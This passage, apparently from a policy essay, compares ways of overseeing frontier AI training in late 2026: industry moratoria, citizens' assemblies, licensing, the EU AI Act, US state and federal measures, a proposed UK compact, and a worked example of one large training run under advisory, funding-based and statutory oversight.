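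This improves on the 2012 flu moratorium, in which the signatories decided for themselves when their aims had been met. It also reduces the disadvantage of stopping first. But Alaga and Schuett acknowledged that competition law might treat an agreement between rivals to stop work as collusion. Sam Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, but improving one's own safeguards is legally much simpler than agreeing with rivals to halt. A company that has to stop when it finds a dangerous ability also has a reason not to look hard for one, so someone else would have to run the tests, or at least check them.

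Landemore and Tang think companies and governments would slow down if they were confident that the others were doing the same. They compare this to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and each is tempted to leave for a hare only because the others might. Evaluators engaged by the companies and using the companies' own risk thresholds can't give rivals that confidence. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments. An assembly could answer Hurlbut's complaint about who sets the terms. But the Cambridge board mattered because it advised a city that could close a laboratory, and a global assembly would have no comparable authority to act on its advice.

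A licence for large training runs would supply the missing power. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues suggested that governments consider licensing alongside safety standards and compulsory reporting. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model may fail, and models can spread quickly. OpenAI also supported licensing at the time.

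Since the paper appeared, industry seems to have worked more to loosen AI rules than to use them against competitors. The usual objection to licensing is that it would protect the biggest companies from competition, as Stigler predicted of regulation in general, and several of the paper's contributors worked for companies that would have been among the first candidates for a licence. But *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American policy research group CSIS, reports that a stricter California bill, SB 1047, faced heavy industry opposition and was vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains that requirement, and the laws that passed are modest and resemble what companies already do.

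This doesn't prove capture, because there is a public-interest argument for the lighter laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

Incident reporting has the widest support and requires the least of companies, but a rule alone may not ensure it happens. In gene therapy, researchers reported few serious events to NIH on time, even though the rule carried a real penalty. Hospitals knew when a patient had died, whereas an AI developer may have to investigate for weeks to learn whether strange behaviour counts as an incident, and often no one else will be able to find out.

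Amodei's proposals for international agreement also vary in difficulty. He thinks countries could most easily ban a few plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and agreeing on a "speed limit" for self-improving AI would be harder still. Somebody would have to keep recalculating a speed limit as the technology changed, whereas a ban on a weapon can last through such changes.

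### What the law can compel in late 2026

| Instrument | What it can compel | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Risk assessment, safeguards, security and incident reports for the most powerful models; withdrawal from the European market | A licence before training or release |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, reports on new models and incident reports | A halt to training or release on safety grounds |
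| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | The same |
| Illinois's AI safety law | Similar duties and a yearly outside audit | The same |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Work by federal agencies on testing | Participation by companies |
| US export controls | An end to foreign nationals' access to a model | Safety precautions for models used at home |
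| Britain's proposed compact | Nothing yet | Anything, unless governments make it binding |

The European law is the strongest. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also conduct its own evaluation of a model and order the company to restrict or withdraw it. CSIS finds that the European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

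The main gap in the European rules is that they apply only to models placed on the European market. A company could train a model elsewhere and use it only for its own research, the use that most worries people who fear self-improving AI. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but it can't order them to stop that use.

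California's law partly turns a company's promises into legal duties, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. The developer can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so a change like Anthropic's removal of its automatic pause would be lawful. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that developers normally have 15 days to report an incident and that fines are capped at $1 million per violation. The earlier bill would have allowed fines of up to 10% of computing costs for a first violation and 30% for later ones, which would have hurt a large company far more.

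New York can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million. Its regulators can also write detailed rules, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), while California relies on recommendations to its legislature to update its definitions. New York's law may therefore be easier to keep up to date, though according to KPMG it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Only Illinois requires outside audits. New York's legislators dropped that requirement before their bill was signed, and California's made audits optional.

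The federal government has mostly avoided compelling AI companies. The June order, which requires no licence, directs three agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. PBS reported that the White House said overseeing every new model would be overreach. The export-control order against Anthropic ten days later shows the government can act fast, but export law lets it decide who may use a model, not how safely a company must build one.

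Congress has considered further oversight. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would require published frameworks, outside audits, and incident reports to a new Commerce Department official, according to Capitol Releases. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). That month, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would go much further by letting the government block a model's release. The draft would also override state AI laws, so a weak final version could leave the public with less protection than it has now. Neither bill appears to have become law.

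On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. It would cover independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Like the WHO's recommendations on genome editing, it would depend on each country to carry it out.

### One training run under three kinds of oversight

Suppose an American company wants to train a model with ten times the computing power of its best existing one, and expects the new model to do much of the company's research. The company's own tests of the current model are worrying but inconclusive.

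An advisory board without statutory power could read a company's training plan, question the engineers and recommend waiting for better safeguards. If the company disagrees, it can start training anyway. The board could then only publicize its objections, and it might not be able to do even that if its members have signed confidentiality agreements. The company also decides whether to show the board the plan at all. The board's advice would count for more if an insurer, a large customer or a legislature were ready to act on it.

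Now suppose the government refuses to give grants or contracts to any developer that trains such a model without approval. Universities would have to comply, but their researchers can't afford such a training run anyway. The company the condition is meant for would compare the federal business it might lose with what it expects to earn from the model. If federal contracts bring in 3% of its revenue and it expects the new model to add 30%, it will give up the contracts. The condition would work only if the company depended on the government for something it could not replace.

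Under a statutory licence, a company would commit an offence by starting a training run without permission, whoever was funding it. The regulator could inspect the data centre, require tests at several points during training, and stop the run after any of them. These tests would deal with much of the measurement problem, because nobody would have to predict at the start everything the finished model will do. The regulator would still need staff who can understand the results, and enough independence to refuse a company that has already spent billions of dollars.

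The company could avoid the licence by training more efficiently or by training in another country. If the licence applied above 10²⁷ operations and efficiency kept improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, two years later the company could match the same performance with about 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations and need no licence. The regulator could lower the threshold, if the statute let it do so without a new vote, but would then have to license many more developers. If the company trained the model in another country, the regulator could do little unless it controlled the chips or the company's access to the home market.

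British embryo inspectors have an easier job than an AI regulator would, because they can count 14 days from a laboratory's records and the count means the same thing every year. Computing power is also easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so an AI regulator would have to keep testing models to check whether its threshold was still right.
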